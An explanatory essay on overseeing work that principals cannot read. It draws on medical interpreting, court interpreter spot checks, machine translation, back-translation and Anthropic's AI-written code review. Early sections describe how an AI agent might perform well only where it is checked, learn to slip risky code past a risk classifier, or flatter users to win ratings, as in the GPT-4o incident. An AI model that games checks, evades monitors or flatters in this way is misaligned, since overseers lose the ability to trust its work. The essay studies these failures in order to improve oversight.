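# Overseeing an AI agent whose outputs the principal cannot read

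## What makes work that one cannot read hard to oversee?

Someone overseeing work they cannot read has to decide whether to rely on it without being able to judge it by inspection. Courts have long had this problem with interpreters, and shareholders with accounts that few of them could audit. AI systems have made it far more common, because they produce code and documents that the people responsible for them often cannot read or have no time to read.

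Suppose an emergency doctor is sending home a patient who reads only Chinese. The doctor writes in English that the patient should "hold the kidney medicine" until they have spoken with their kidney doctor, but a translation program turns this into an instruction to keep taking it. Neither of them can catch the error, because the doctor cannot read the Chinese and the patient does not know what the instruction should be. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) recounts this real mistranslation, which Khoong and colleagues got from Google Translate in a test on emergency department instructions. Most translations in that test were acceptable, but a small number contained potentially life-threatening mistakes.

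When an AI system delivers a change to a company's billing software, a manager who cannot program has to accept or reject it without being able to read the code. The demonstration may look right even if the change double-charges customers who move house in February.

Economists call the doctor and the manager principals. A principal is the person or body whom the work serves and who must decide whether to rely on it, and the agent is the person or AI system that does the work. Both principals lack a trusted reader, someone who can read the output and whom they have good reason to believe. The patient's teenage son may read both languages, but the doctor does not know how well, or what he would leave out to spare his mother.

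### Unreadable and unread

The most obvious obstacle is language. Deng and colleagues note that most research on trust in machine learning has studied users who know the field or can at least apply common sense to the answer. People who need a translation usually cannot judge it in either way, because they do not know one of the two languages. Of the 20 American clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed, one surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, where the surgeon could tell whether the result was correct. Better software does not remove this difficulty and in one respect adds to it, because users are likely to trust it more, and its remaining errors appear in fluent sentences with no sign that anything is wrong.

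Technical form is a different obstacle. The manager may know the billing rules better than the programmers do and still be unable to find them in the code. Unlike the doctor, though, the manager can run the program and watch what it does, at least for the inputs that somebody thinks to try.

Work can also be in plain English but on a subject the reader does not know. A hospital administrator can follow every sentence of a specialist's report on dialysis and have no idea whether it is right. This may be the most misleading case, because the administrator comes away feeling that they have read the report. The obstacles can combine. If the report were in Chinese, a translator could make it readable to an English-speaking administrator, who still could not tell whether it was right.

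Unlike the other causes, volume leaves work unread even when people could read it. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, is a clear current example. By late October 2026 it had filed the prospectus for its planned share offering, Anthropic's *S-1*. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), a Spanish-language news report on the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 figure, and engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. It also doesn't give the share of generated code that goes into use without human changes. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how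 much of the code a person examined, though it is a fair guide to how much Claude wrote.

The number of changes gives a better sense of the reading load. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its shared code in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people doing nothing else for eight hours.

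The engineers who build Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can read code, but they can't easily keep up with the volume. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes manual line-by-line review at the team's current pace as "incredibly difficult if not impossible", and the team has moved most of the reading to machines. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without the history of the session that produced it. More agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. There is also a separate security review. A classifier (a program that sorts changes by risk) sets whether zero, one or two people must approve, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change.

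Besides letting bugs through, that arrangement can weaken a team's shared understanding of its code, which, according to Wang, code review helps build. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That is normal for a large program. But if people stop reading part of a program for lack of time, they eventually lose the background they would need to judge a change to it, even if they later have the time.

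Waiting to see the outcome does not always help either. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Their example was the removal of an appendix, where the patient has the same experience whether or not the organ was diseased. The discharge sheet is similar. If the patient's kidneys get worse, the disease is enough to explain it, and nobody goes back to check the Chinese text. Software is a mixed case, since users will notice a crash but may not notice a security hole.

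### Mistakes, carelessness and deception

An agent's work can be wrong because the agent tried and failed, because it did not try very hard, or because it knew the work was wrong and presented it as right. These cases can look identical from the outside, but checking affects them very differently.

A principal who cannot read a program that calculates drug doses from patients' weights can still test it on 20 cases worked by a pharmacist. If the programmer confused pounds with kilograms, nearly every case will come out wrong, and the test reveals the mistake. If the programmer carelessly failed to handle newborns, the test reveals this only if the pharmacist happened to include one. But a programmer who has seen the 20 cases and wants to deceive the principal can write a program that returns the right dose for those 20 weights and a wrong one for other patients. The program will pass every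 case, and the principal will be worse off than before the test, because they will trust the program more without knowing any more about the doses it gives other patients.

How much a principal can learn from checking part of the work depends on where the errors fall. Honest mistakes do not depend on where the principal looks, so the checked cases can represent the unchecked ones. A careless agent makes the checked cases less representative, because it tends to put effort where somebody will notice. A deceptive agent that knows what the check covers puts its errors elsewhere, so a clean result gives no information about the unchecked work.

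The clinicians whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had devised their own checks on human interpreters. They asked the interpreter to repeat in English what the patient had just heard, noticed how long the interpreter had spoken with the patient compared with how much came back, and watched the patient's face. They also asked patients to explain the plan in their own words, which medical schools teach as "teach-back". These are sensible precautions against misunderstanding, and the timing may expose an interpreter who drops half of what the doctor says. They would be weak against an interpreter who meant to mislead, because the doctor can see the patient's face directly but gets both the English repetition and the patient's answer through the interpreter.

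Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the score comes from a check that misses a certain kind of flaw, training does not discourage that flaw, and may even favour it where the flawed answer is easier to produce or more pleasing. The principal then gets the same pattern of work that a dishonest programmer would produce, good where it is checked and bad elsewhere, whether or not the system has anything that should be called an intention to deceive. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Leike (2023) raised a version of this worry, that a system might come to understand better than its supervisors which tasks they can evaluate, and behave well only on those. Leike did not know how to rule this out.

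### Testing oversight with a sandwich

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Leike explained the hope behind it with the example of an AI that writes an entire codebase. A person would struggle to find subtle bugs in the code, but if a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm the failure, which is much easier. If the second model reports no bugs, however, the code may be clean, or the model may have missed a bug.

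Such methods are hard to test, because if people cannot judge the work, it is unclear how anyone can tell whether a method helped them judge it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Samuel Bowman and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to do so, using tasks on which human specialists succeed but the AI model and unaided non-specialists both fail. The non-specialists work with the model to get the best answers they can, and the specialists are involved only at the end, to score the results. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model sits between people who know less than it does and people who know more.

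Their first experiment used two question-answering tasks, which match two of the obstacles above. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, matches missing subject knowledge. QuALITY, which has questions about long passages that participants had too little time to read properly, matches having too much to read. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the model alone and than they had done unaided, so they must have caught some of its errors instead of just copying it. This result is encouraging for such a simple method, but the assistant was merely unreliable, so it is weak evidence about a model that training has made good at getting people to accept wrong answers.

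Later experiments in which two models debate before a less informed judge have kept the basic arrangement. As Leike observed a few months after the first experiment, sandwiching works only where there are human experts one can trust, and the supply of such experts shrinks as models improve. Models now match specialists on MMLU itself.

Leike proposed planting errors, so that no expert has to grade the answers, because the researchers already know which flaws they introduced. They take a real question and answer, introduce a subtle flaw into the answer, and show people either the original or the flawed version at random. They then compare how often people find the flaw with and without an AI assistant. In an earlier experiment on summaries, which Leike described, people who saw criticisms written by a model found more flaws, both in summaries with deliberate errors and in ordinary ones. A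 member of his audience objected that people or their assistants might learn to spot signs of tampering rather than errors, and Leike agreed that removing such cues could be hard. Planted flaws also resemble natural ones only as far as the researchers can imagine what natural flaws look like.

### Four questions for any method

The checker may not be independent of the agent. Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the Claude Code team, according to Osmani (2026) in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. A reviewer with a fresh context does not share the assumptions of the session that wrote the code, but it has the same training and so perhaps the same blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer who writes as paddo (2026) went through his own logs and found 51 occasions on which a different model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed.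 The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is a lot, but it comes from one person's work, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, so the count does not show how much using a different model helped.

A check may fail to reveal serious errors. A reviewer who gave the kidney patient's sheet a mark for overall quality might well have passed it, since one wrong verb hardly changes an average. Some checks do harm by reassuring people. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that the mere presence of extra information about an AI system's output can raise trust, even when that information points to an error. At Anthropic, according to Wang, the share of Claude Code changes that the team had to undo fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of merged changes more than doubled. This is evidence that machine review did not let through a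 surge of bad changes, although on those round figures the number of undone changes still rose by about a fifth. But a team undoes a change after somebody notices a problem, so the measure is little evidence about errors that stay hidden.

Oversight is harder when the agent can adapt to the check. The version of Google Translate that garbled the kidney instruction did not adapt to the doctor's habits, but a human interpreter can learn them over months. An AI system under training may meet the same check many thousands of times, with each round nudging it towards whatever passes. If developers trained a model against a classifier like the one that decides whether a person must look at a change, the model could learn to write risky changes in a form the classifier rates as safe.

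Work that one cannot read is harder to oversee when no trusted reader exists anywhere to validate the check. That reader need not be present every time. Bilingual clinicians could test a translation program thoroughly once, on behalf of every doctor who will use it, and the clinicians in the interviews wanted something like this from a hospital board or a medical society. Without it, they kept Google Translate out of conversations about consent. A kidney specialist told the interviewers, "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." Anthropic could have some of its many employees who read code examine a sample in depth. For a language that no outsider speaks, or a result beyond every human expert, there may be no such reader, and then nobody can count the errors that the check missed.

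## How often do interpreters err, and who notices?

Counting an interpreter's errors requires someone who understands both languages and has time to review the conversation. Researchers record a consultation and usually transcribe it, and bilingual coders compare what each person said with what the interpreter passed on. In a 2003 study of children's hospital visits in the United States, Glenn Flores and colleagues used five types of error. Omissions leave something out, additions put something in, and substitutions replace a word or phrase with one that means something else. Editorialising presents the interpreter's own view as the speaker's, and false fluency is the use of a wrong word or one that does not exist in the language. Raters then judge whether each error could have affected the patient's care.

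Chauhan, Walton and colleagues (2020), in *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, list some of the errors from those visits. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on how much of an antibiotic to give. One mother was told to put amoxicillin, which children take by mouth, into both of her child's ears. An instruction to use hydrocortisone cream on a facial rash was interpreted as an instruction to apply it to the whole body. An interpreter also told a mother not to answer personal questions, which is hard to explain by a limited vocabulary. The coding records the error but not the motive, so the totals combine honest mistakes, carelessness and deliberate interference.

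Flores and colleagues counted 396 errors in only 13 visits, about 31 a visit, and judged that 63% of the errors had a potential clinical consequence. That percentage reflects how serious the errors were, not how frequent, so an excellent interpreter who made two errors in an hour, one of them about a dose, would score 50%. The rating also covers errors that could have caused harm, whether or not they did.

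In 2012 Flores and colleagues published a larger study of 57 visits, again with Spanish-speaking families. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter (an untrained person such as a relative or colleague), and 10 had no interpreter. The share of errors with a potential consequence was 12% with professionals, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. These figures don't establish that a relative is no better than no interpreter, because ten visits are too few to make a gap of two percentage points meaningful, and families who manage without an interpreter may know more English to begin with.

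The fall from 63% to these much lower figures is a reason to be cautious about the method. Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, suggest that the two studies had different kinds of ad hoc interpreter. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the share for professionals fell just as steeply, from 53% to 12%. Raters may have applied a stricter definition of harm in the second study, or the visits may have differed. Comparisons between groups within one study are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

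The most useful comparison in the 2012 study is between professionals with more and less training. Of the errors made by those with at least 100 hours of training, 2% were potentially harmful, against 12% for those with less. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference, which means that chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. The 2% is probably based on few errors, though, because the figure for all professionals was also 12%. Years of experience, unlike training, made no significant difference. One plausible reason is that interpreters rarely learn of their own errors on the job, since neither the doctor nor the patient can point them out.

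A 2015 study by Nápoles and colleagues comes closer than these percentages to giving the chance that a particular statement is interpreted correctly. They divided 32 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking patients into short stretches of speech and coded each as accurate or not. Ad hoc interpreters got 54% of the coded stretches wrong, while professionals got 25% wrong in person and 23% wrong over video. A visit contained 27 errors on average, and physicians rated about 7% of errors, or roughly two per visit, as moderately or highly significant. Even with a professional, then, a doctor should expect many small errors and occasionally a serious one.

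All three studies are small and cover Spanish and English in American clinics. Labaf and colleagues instead recorded 20 interviews in Tehran emergency departments in which a relative interpreted between a Persian-speaking doctor and a patient who spoke only Azeri. Two Azeri-speaking physicians independently reviewed the recordings and agreed perfectly on omissions. They agreed less well on mistranslations, where the kappa coefficient (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 1 as complete agreement) was 0.58 in one direction of translation and 0.69 in the other. This makes sense, because a missing sentence is easy to hear, but two fluent speakers may differ over whether a synonym is close enough.

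One physician found 61 errors and the other 66, or about three per interview, a tenth of the rate in the 2003 American study. The gap may be partly because the relatives were told to translate everything and the interviews lasted only 15 minutes. Some of it probably also comes from the counting method, because people listening to a recording miss things that coders find in a transcript. Labaf and colleagues say about half the errors were important, but their own counts were 22 of 61 for one physician and 23 of 66 for the other, a little over a third.

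Interpreters made about four-fifths of the errors when relaying the patient's words to the doctor, and most of those were additions. Relatives who lived with the patient added the most, perhaps because they thought they already knew the answers. Additions may be the hardest errors for the doctor to notice, because they sound like a full and helpful reply, whereas an omission can leave an odd gap.

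A trained interpreter in the room does not always correct errors either. Kwan and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who used wrong words when they spoke Spanish themselves. In visits with a hospital interpreter, the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone for 58% of these errors. The interpreter was in the room for the other 42% but did not correct the clinician, perhaps because the meaning seemed clear enough or to avoid embarrassing a doctor.

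Hospitals' incident reports may have a similar gap. In 2007 Divi and colleagues compared 1,083 reports of adverse events in American hospitals. They found, according to Chauhan and colleagues, that some physical harm occurred in 49.1% of the reported events involving patients with limited English, against 29.5% for English speakers. Language barriers may well make accidents more harmful, but the same difference would appear if staff overlooked the milder accidents of patients they could not talk to and reported only those with visible injuries.

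### Machine translation of medical instructions

Written translations are easier to test because researchers can take their time over a fixed text. In 2019 Khoong and colleagues, whose test produced the mistranslated kidney instruction, put 100 sets of emergency discharge instructions through Google Translate. It translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The share of sentences with potential for significant harm was 2% in Spanish and 8% in Chinese. Each set had six or seven sentences, so the Chinese rate amounts to about one potentially harmful sentence for every two patients.

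Accuracy varies even more across languages. In 2021, Taira and colleagues asked native speakers to judge Google's translations of common emergency instructions. The translations kept the original meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% of the time in Armenian. In 2024, Brewster and colleagues compared Google Translate and ChatGPT with professional translators on instructions for children leaving hospital. Both programs did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese, but made potentially harmful errors much more often in Haitian Creole.

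Translation programs have improved since these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would get today. The gap between languages is likely to last longer, because developers have less text to train on in Armenian or Haitian Creole and fewer people to report errors. A hospital therefore needs an accuracy figure for each language, measured on the version it uses. The 81% accuracy for Chinese sentences does not show that the programs are better than professional interpreters, who managed 75% in the study by Nápoles and colleagues, because interpreters work live, from speech, and the coders in the two studies applied different standards.

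### Complaints and spot checks in the courts

Outside research, almost nobody checks an interpreter's work against a recording. The courts of England and Wales are a well-documented example of what a principal relies on instead. The Ministry of Justice buys interpreting from thebigword and pays another company, The Language Shop, to check its quality. The service handles about 17,000 bookings a month in more than 150 languages. The Public Services Committee of the House of Lords took evidence on it from October 2024 and reported in March 2025. According to the report's summary, which the Chartered Institute of Linguists published, official statistics showed complaints in only 1% of cases. The committee still concluded from what interpreters and lawyers told it that the service posed a significant risk to justice.

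Very few of the complaints were about the interpreting itself. In January 2025 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, reported 751 complaints for 2024 in a letter to the committee, *Public Services Committee* (2025). Of these, 17 concerned the quality of interpreting and a third concerned conduct, such as unprofessional behaviour or late cancellations. Sackman's *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report on Interpreting services* (2025), from May, put the year's total at 1,206. The first count probably stopped in September, since the difference matches the complaint rate the ministry gives for the last quarter. Complaints about quality came to about 0.01% of completed bookings.

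The lawyers who gave evidence to the committee explained why that number could be so small. Susan Grocott, a family barrister, said in the first session (Public Services Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024) that poor interpreting matters less when someone else in court speaks the language well, because that person will point out the problem. That person might be another lawyer or an interpreter hired by a solicitor to sit with the client. Grocott worried about cases where no such person is present, because a witness who looks puzzled may be puzzled by the question rather than by the interpreting. Family courts used to book two interpreters and now book one, which removes one of the people most likely to notice errors.

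Even a lawyer who notices an error has little reason to complain. Grocott had never done so, because nobody had explained that there was a system. Philip Stott, a criminal barrister, did not know which of several bodies to write to and had not been asked for feedback in about 20 years. He said a barrister's job is to fix the problem and get on with the case. The ministry accepts complaints only in English and Welsh. In its May response, the ministry pointed out that people could put the complaints information through Google Translate, so a defendant with a bad interpreter would need machine translation to learn how to complain. By September it was discussing with its suppliers how users might flag a complaint in their own language.

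Missing interpreters help to separate these two obstacles, because everyone in the room can see when an interpreter is absent. Ministry officials confirmed, in the Public Services Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) from its second session, that 618 trials did not go ahead in 2023 because there was no interpreter, while only 322 complaints gave that reason. *Disconnect: the state of court language services*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, reports that the contractor failed to fill over 12,000 requests that year. So people complained about fewer than 3% of these visible failures, although staff found a replacement elsewhere for many of them.

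Suppose, for illustration, that interpreting went badly in 15% of bookings and that people complained about it as readily as they did about unfilled requests. Quality complaints would then come to about 0.4% of bookings. The ministry's figure is less than a twentieth of that. This estimate is rough, because lawyers may be slower to accuse an interpreter of incompetence than to report one missing. Still, it suggests that reluctance to complain doesn't fully explain the low figure, and that nobody in court recognises many of the errors.

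The 15% failure rate comes from assessors at The Language Shop, the only people whose job was to check the interpreting. Sam Lingard of The Language Shop described their work in the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2024) from December. The assessors have all worked as court interpreters, and they usually sit unannounced in the public gallery and score an interpreter against set criteria. They try to do this for about 1% of bookings, or some 2,000 a year. An interpreter who fails has to interpret a role-played conversation for an assessor, and is removed from the register after failing that too. Lingard said that about 70% had passed when the contract began eight years earlier and that the figure was now closer to 85%.

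Complaints probably miss a great deal, but a failure rate near 15% beside a quality complaint rate of 0.01% doesn't prove that they miss nearly everything, because the two rates measure different things. An assessor judges whether an interpreter reached a standard, and an interpreter can fall short of it without affecting the case, or pass and still get one important answer wrong. The assessments also cover all the ministry's services, including telephone calls with probation officers, so the failure rate is not specific to courts.

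The sample is not random either, although a ministry official had told the committee that it was "completely randomised". Lingard explained that the company picks bookings where it has a chance of completing an assessment, and gives most weight to who has been assessed and how recently. This spreads the checks across interpreters rather than hearings, so an interpreter with five bookings a year may count for as much as one with 200. If the busier interpreters are better, the 85% figure understates how well the typical hearing goes. The company had also spent a lot of time refining its choice of bookings, so some of the rise from 70% could come from that rather than from better interpreting.

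Assessors cannot check much of the work. They do not assess in closed courts, which excludes most family hearings, and Stott doubted that anyone in a public gallery could hear an interpreter whispering to a defendant in the dock. In the rarest languages there may be only two or three working interpreters in the country. They know one another, so the company has no practical way to find an assessor, and a careless interpreter would recognise one anyway. None of the barristers who gave evidence had ever seen a check in court, and the *Counsel* article suggests that perhaps checks happened only on recorded telephone calls. That looks wrong, since with checks on 1% of bookings a barrister would rarely be present for one, and would not recognise a stranger in the gallery as an assessor.

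The ministry collects information about quality failures that could resolve some of this, but does not release it. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice* (2021) refers to 59 people who had failed spot checks since January 2019. About 2,000 checks a year with at least 15% failing would have produced hundreds of failures, even allowing for the pandemic. The 59 may be only those who went on to fail the role play, or there may have been far fewer checks in those years.

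### What the ministry replied

The ministry rejected the committee's main conclusion. In the May response, Sackman argued that quality was high enough, citing the low number of complaints and no recorded mistrial or miscarriage of justice due to interpreting. The response also argued that lawyers look after their clients' interests, and that what people say in court is scrutinized so closely that it would be clear if someone was struggling to follow. The ministry said its assessors do find failures and that it tells the judge when this happens. It refused to publish rules on when it would tell the parties, saying that decision belongs to the court.

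The lack of a single known miscarriage of justice counts for something in criminal trials where the defence has brought its own interpreter, because a gross error there has a reasonable chance of coming out. It counts for much less in a family hearing with one interpreter and no assessor, because nobody can appeal over a mistranslated answer until someone discovers the mistranslation. In the debate on the report, Lord Blencathra, a member of the committee, asked, "if the interpreter is misinterpreting, who is to know?" (Hansard, *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)*, 2025). Lord Shipley had expected the inquiry to uncover miscarriages of justice and concluded that nobody was collecting the evidence that would reveal them.

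The ministry promised changes under new contracts due to start in October 2026. An independent review would cover the assessors and their methods. The assessors would also choose their checks by risk, so an interpreter who mostly works in closed courts might get priority for a check when working in an open one. That is a sensible substitute for a check in a closed court if the problem is poor skill, because an interpreter's vocabulary is the same in both courts. It works less well if the interpreter takes more care when strangers might be listening.

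The ministry has been stricter with software than with interpreters. According to Hansard, the minister who replied to the debate said the ministry had tested speech-to-text software on extradition judgments at Westminster Magistrates' Court for 15 months from November 2021. The software was 94% accurate, which the ministry considered too low to extend the test. If the figure counts words, about one in 17 was wrong, which is a lot in a legal judgment. But the ministry has published no comparable figure for its interpreters, so it cannot show that they meet the same standard.

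### Do user ratings of AI have the same gap?

A complaint rate depends on how many errors there are, how many of them somebody can see, and how many of the people who see them report them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on an AI system make errors easier to report but don't help people see them. A patient can tell that a translated discharge sheet is polite and clear, and will give it a good rating even if it contains an instruction to keep taking the wrong medicine.

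An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 partly supports this. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had liked it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The episode shows ratings rewarding what people enjoy, but it does not show how many factual errors the same users failed to notice.

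Courts put a mild form of the same pressure on interpreters. An interpreter who receives three complaints in a year can be removed from the register, so an inaccurate interpreter who is punctual and courteous is safer than an accurate one who keeps cancelling. Training an AI system on ratings applies that pressure to every answer. The *Counsel* article asks what would happen if courts used only AI interpreters. There would be no second interpreter in the room who might happen to notice an error, and lawyers would again have to look for signs of one in the witness's face.

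Ratings would be more useful if companies recorded who gave them. A translation service could ask users whether they read both languages and separate the ratings of those who do, such as the surgeon who trusted Google Translate only for Spanish. If bilingual users reported wrong meanings ten times as often as other users did on similar texts, the company could make a first estimate of how many errors the others were missing.

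## Does translating a text back reveal its errors?

A doctor who reads only English can use back-translation to check a Chinese discharge sheet. Someone who has not seen the English original translates the Chinese back into English, and the doctor compares the two English texts. This would probably have exposed the mistranslated kidney instruction, because an accurate back-translation would have started with "keep taking" instead of "hold".

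Back-translation comes from research with questionnaires. Behr and Hanke (2019), in conference slides, call the psychologist Richard Brislin its "father" for an article he published in 1970. They list its basic steps: translate the questionnaire, translate it back, compare the two versions in the original language, and correct the translation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, Tyupa (2011) says researchers in nursing, marketing and educational testing also use it widely. Online translation programs now let anyone translate a text back with a click.

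The check compares the original English text with the English produced by translating it back. It fails when a bad translation comes back matching the original or a good one comes back different.

A bad translation can produce the original text when translated back because it is too literal. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put the phrase "tit for tat" through the online program Babelfish and got the Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless (a melharuco is a small bird). Babelfish then translated this back into English as "tit for tat". Programs of that period translated word by word when they could not analyse a phrase, so translating back reversed the same word substitutions.

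The back-translator may also repair the error. Someone who reads in Chinese that a patient should take an antibiotic "for seven hours" will guess that the writer meant seven days, and may write "days" without thinking. A modern language model can do the same, because it has learned to produce likely-sounding English. The better the back-translator knows what such texts normally contain, the easier such repairs are.

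A good translation can also produce a back-translation that differs from the original. Somers gives an acceptable Italian version of "Select this link to look at our home page" that came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". The errors were introduced in the translation back into English, but someone who reads no Italian cannot know that. Sometimes the texts differ even though neither translator has made a mistake. If a questionnaire asks whether people can walk a few blocks, a translator may sensibly change this to a few hundred metres for a country where people don't measure distance in blocks, and the back-translation will then differ from the original.

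### What a match is worth

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 translated sheets contain a serious error, and that a mismatch appears for 80% of the bad sheets and 20% of the good ones. The doctor will see 260 mismatches, of which 80 come from bad sheets, so a sheet with a mismatch has a 31% chance of being bad. Of the 740 sheets that match, 20 are bad, so a match reduces the risk from 10% to 2.7%.

In general, if *b* is the share of translations that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones that produce a mismatch, and *f* the share of good ones that do, the chance that a matching translation is bad is

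*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Now suppose that the back-translator tends to repair the translator's errors, or shares the misunderstandings that caused them, so that only 30% of bad sheets produce a mismatch. Of the 790 sheets that match, 70 (8.9%) will be bad. The risk was 10% before the check, so the doctor learns almost nothing from a match. If bad sheets produced mismatches 20% of the time, as good sheets do, the doctor would learn nothing. Below that rate, a matching sheet would be slightly more likely to be bad than an unchecked one. For example, if only 10% of bad sheets produced a mismatch, 11% of the matching sheets would be bad.

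The doctor cannot tell which of these situations applies, because a matching sheet looks equally reassuring in all of them. Someone who reads both languages has to measure the detection rate. They could do this once, on a sample, but the result would apply only to similar texts and to the same pair of translators.

### Fifty years of argument about questionnaires

Survey researchers have studied back-translation longer than anyone else, and many now distrust it. Dept points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that Brislin himself described the method's shortcomings, though Dept runs a company that sells other ways of checking translations. In *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, Ozolins, Hale and colleagues cite numerous reviews showing that health researchers often adopt the method uncritically, and add that many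 fail to document how they carried it out. When researchers report only that they back-translated a questionnaire, readers cannot tell who compared the versions or what changed as a result.

Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) examined how well the comparison works, using back-translation records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. New reviewers repeated the comparison that the survey's own reviewers had made, and native speakers checked the translations themselves. The people comparing the English texts did not consistently detect the same flaws. Back-translation uncovered some problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. In terms of the formula, *f* was too high and *d* too low, and both depended on who compared the texts.

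In an experiment published in 2015, Epstein and colleagues compared back-translation with the usual alternative, a committee of experts who discuss the translation. They produced four French versions of a health-education questionnaire, using a committee, back-translation, both or neither. Bilingual assessors ranked the committee versions highest, and back-translation added little. But the four versions had very similar statistical properties when patients filled them in, so some of the flaws that assessors dislike may hardly matter for a survey. They might matter more on a discharge sheet, where one wrong verb can change what a patient does.

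A committee needs several people who read both languages. Survey organisations can hire such people, so it is fair to criticise their use of back-translation as worse than a committee. The doctor has no such people and must compare back-translation with having no check at all, which may well be worse.

A more awkward objection to using a human back-translator is that they can read the Chinese, so the doctor could show them both texts and ask whether the translation is right. This would use everything they know, including their sense of whether a phrase sounds odd or rude in Chinese, which is mostly lost in an English version. But a back-translator who has not seen the original is less likely to read the expected meaning into the Chinese, and back-translation lets the doctor judge an English text rather than rely on someone else's verdict.

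### Round trips by machine

Machine translation makes it easy to translate a text back, so people use the round trip to judge programs as well as texts. Somers tested this method by putting four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online programs and back again. He scored the translations in each direction with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a correct one. The correlation between the forward and round-trip scores was −0.04, so the round-trip score did not help predict the quality of the forward translation. Another scoring method gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers also considered too weak to help. The round trip also failed to show which texts were hard to translate, with correlations of −0.31 and 0.59 when he compared three easy texts with three hard ones.

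Somers concluded that round trips are good for "absolutely nothing", but he warned that both scoring methods give credit for matching words even when the sentence is nonsense. A sentence that began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" would have scored 0.59 out of 1 on BLEU. Some of his bad round trips therefore scored well even though an English reader would have rejected them.

Recent work is more favourable to round-trip translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had a language model compare the meaning of the original and returned texts instead of counting shared words. They ranked six models by round-trip score and compared the result with the ranking on LMArena, where users rate models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six models means that the rankings differed only in the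 order of one neighbouring pair. Skorobogat and colleagues also tested texts chosen to be difficult for round trips, and found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up.

That is good evidence for using round trips to choose a model, but much weaker evidence about a particular discharge sheet, because errors that the back-translation hides can average out over hundreds of texts and still be fatal in one. Even a model's score can be hard to interpret. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models on 100 English sentences in 29 languages, has the same model translate in both directions and acknowledges that the score therefore mixes the quality of the two translations. A model that writes Finnish well but reads it badly will get a poor score for its Finnish.

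Round trips can also help decide which translations a bilingual person should read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applied them to English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. A reviewer who read only the 20% of translations with the worst round-trip scores would have found 67% of the major errors, and about one in four of the translations they read would have contained one. This is far better than reading 20% at random, but the study deliberately included many risky passages, and a simpler score that needed no back-translation did about as well.

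### When the back-translator knows too much

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured how much a back-translator's tendencies can undermine back-translation as a check for errors. The texts were operator manuals for farm machinery, which a manufacturer might publish in 20 languages with no one able to check them all. The test set contained 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, such as a missing "not", a number ten times too large, or "should" in place of "must". A small language model then translated the altered sentences back into English.

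Before any special training, the model's English back-translations revealed 87% of the planted errors, not counting missing conditions, which the automatic scoring handled badly. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might to improve its translations. The share of errors revealed fell to 67% overall, and from 94% to 30% for weakened obligations. Standard measures of translation quality meanwhile improved, so a company looking at those would have thought the new back-translator was better.

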